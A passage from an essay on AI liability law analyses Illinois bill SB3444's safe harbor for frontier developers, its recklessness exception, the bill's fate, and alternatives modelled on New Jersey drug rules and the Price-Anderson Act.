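Supporters can argue that developers need predictable rules, and that a company will describe a risk more honestly if admitting it won't ruin the company. Viscusi's results support the second argument. Liability may also be a poor way to pay for a catastrophe. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one, in which case victims could win in court and still go largely unpaid.

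But the bill required very little in return. The protocol had to describe the developer's thresholds and give an "illustrative summary" of what the developer *might* do on reaching them. It didn't have to keep the risk below any level, and no official had to approve it. Because the condition covered only conduct before release, a company that carelessly switched off its filters a month after release might have kept its protection unless a court found it reckless. The company would have received something close to the protection in *Riegel* with less review than in *Lohr*.

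The exception for recklessness could also undo some of the gain in honesty. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known and serious risk, and a published estimate is good evidence of what the company knew. A developer could therefore still decide that writing "very low" is legally safer than publishing a number.

The bill stalled in the Senate, which sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead passed a law that only the attorney general can enforce. From 1 January 2028, it will require large developers to publish frameworks that cover risk thresholds, among other topics, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

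Legislators could encourage honest estimates in ways that hurt victims less. New Jersey generally bars punitive damages over FDA-approved drugs, unless the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented required information, but patients can still seek compensation. A similar rule could stop juries from punishing an AI developer for publishing a risk estimate in good faith, while leaving the neighbour's $5 million claim intact. For catastrophes, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a better model than SB 3444. It limits the nuclear industry's liability, but ensures there is money to compensate victims by making reactor owners carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund that now exceeds $10 billion.
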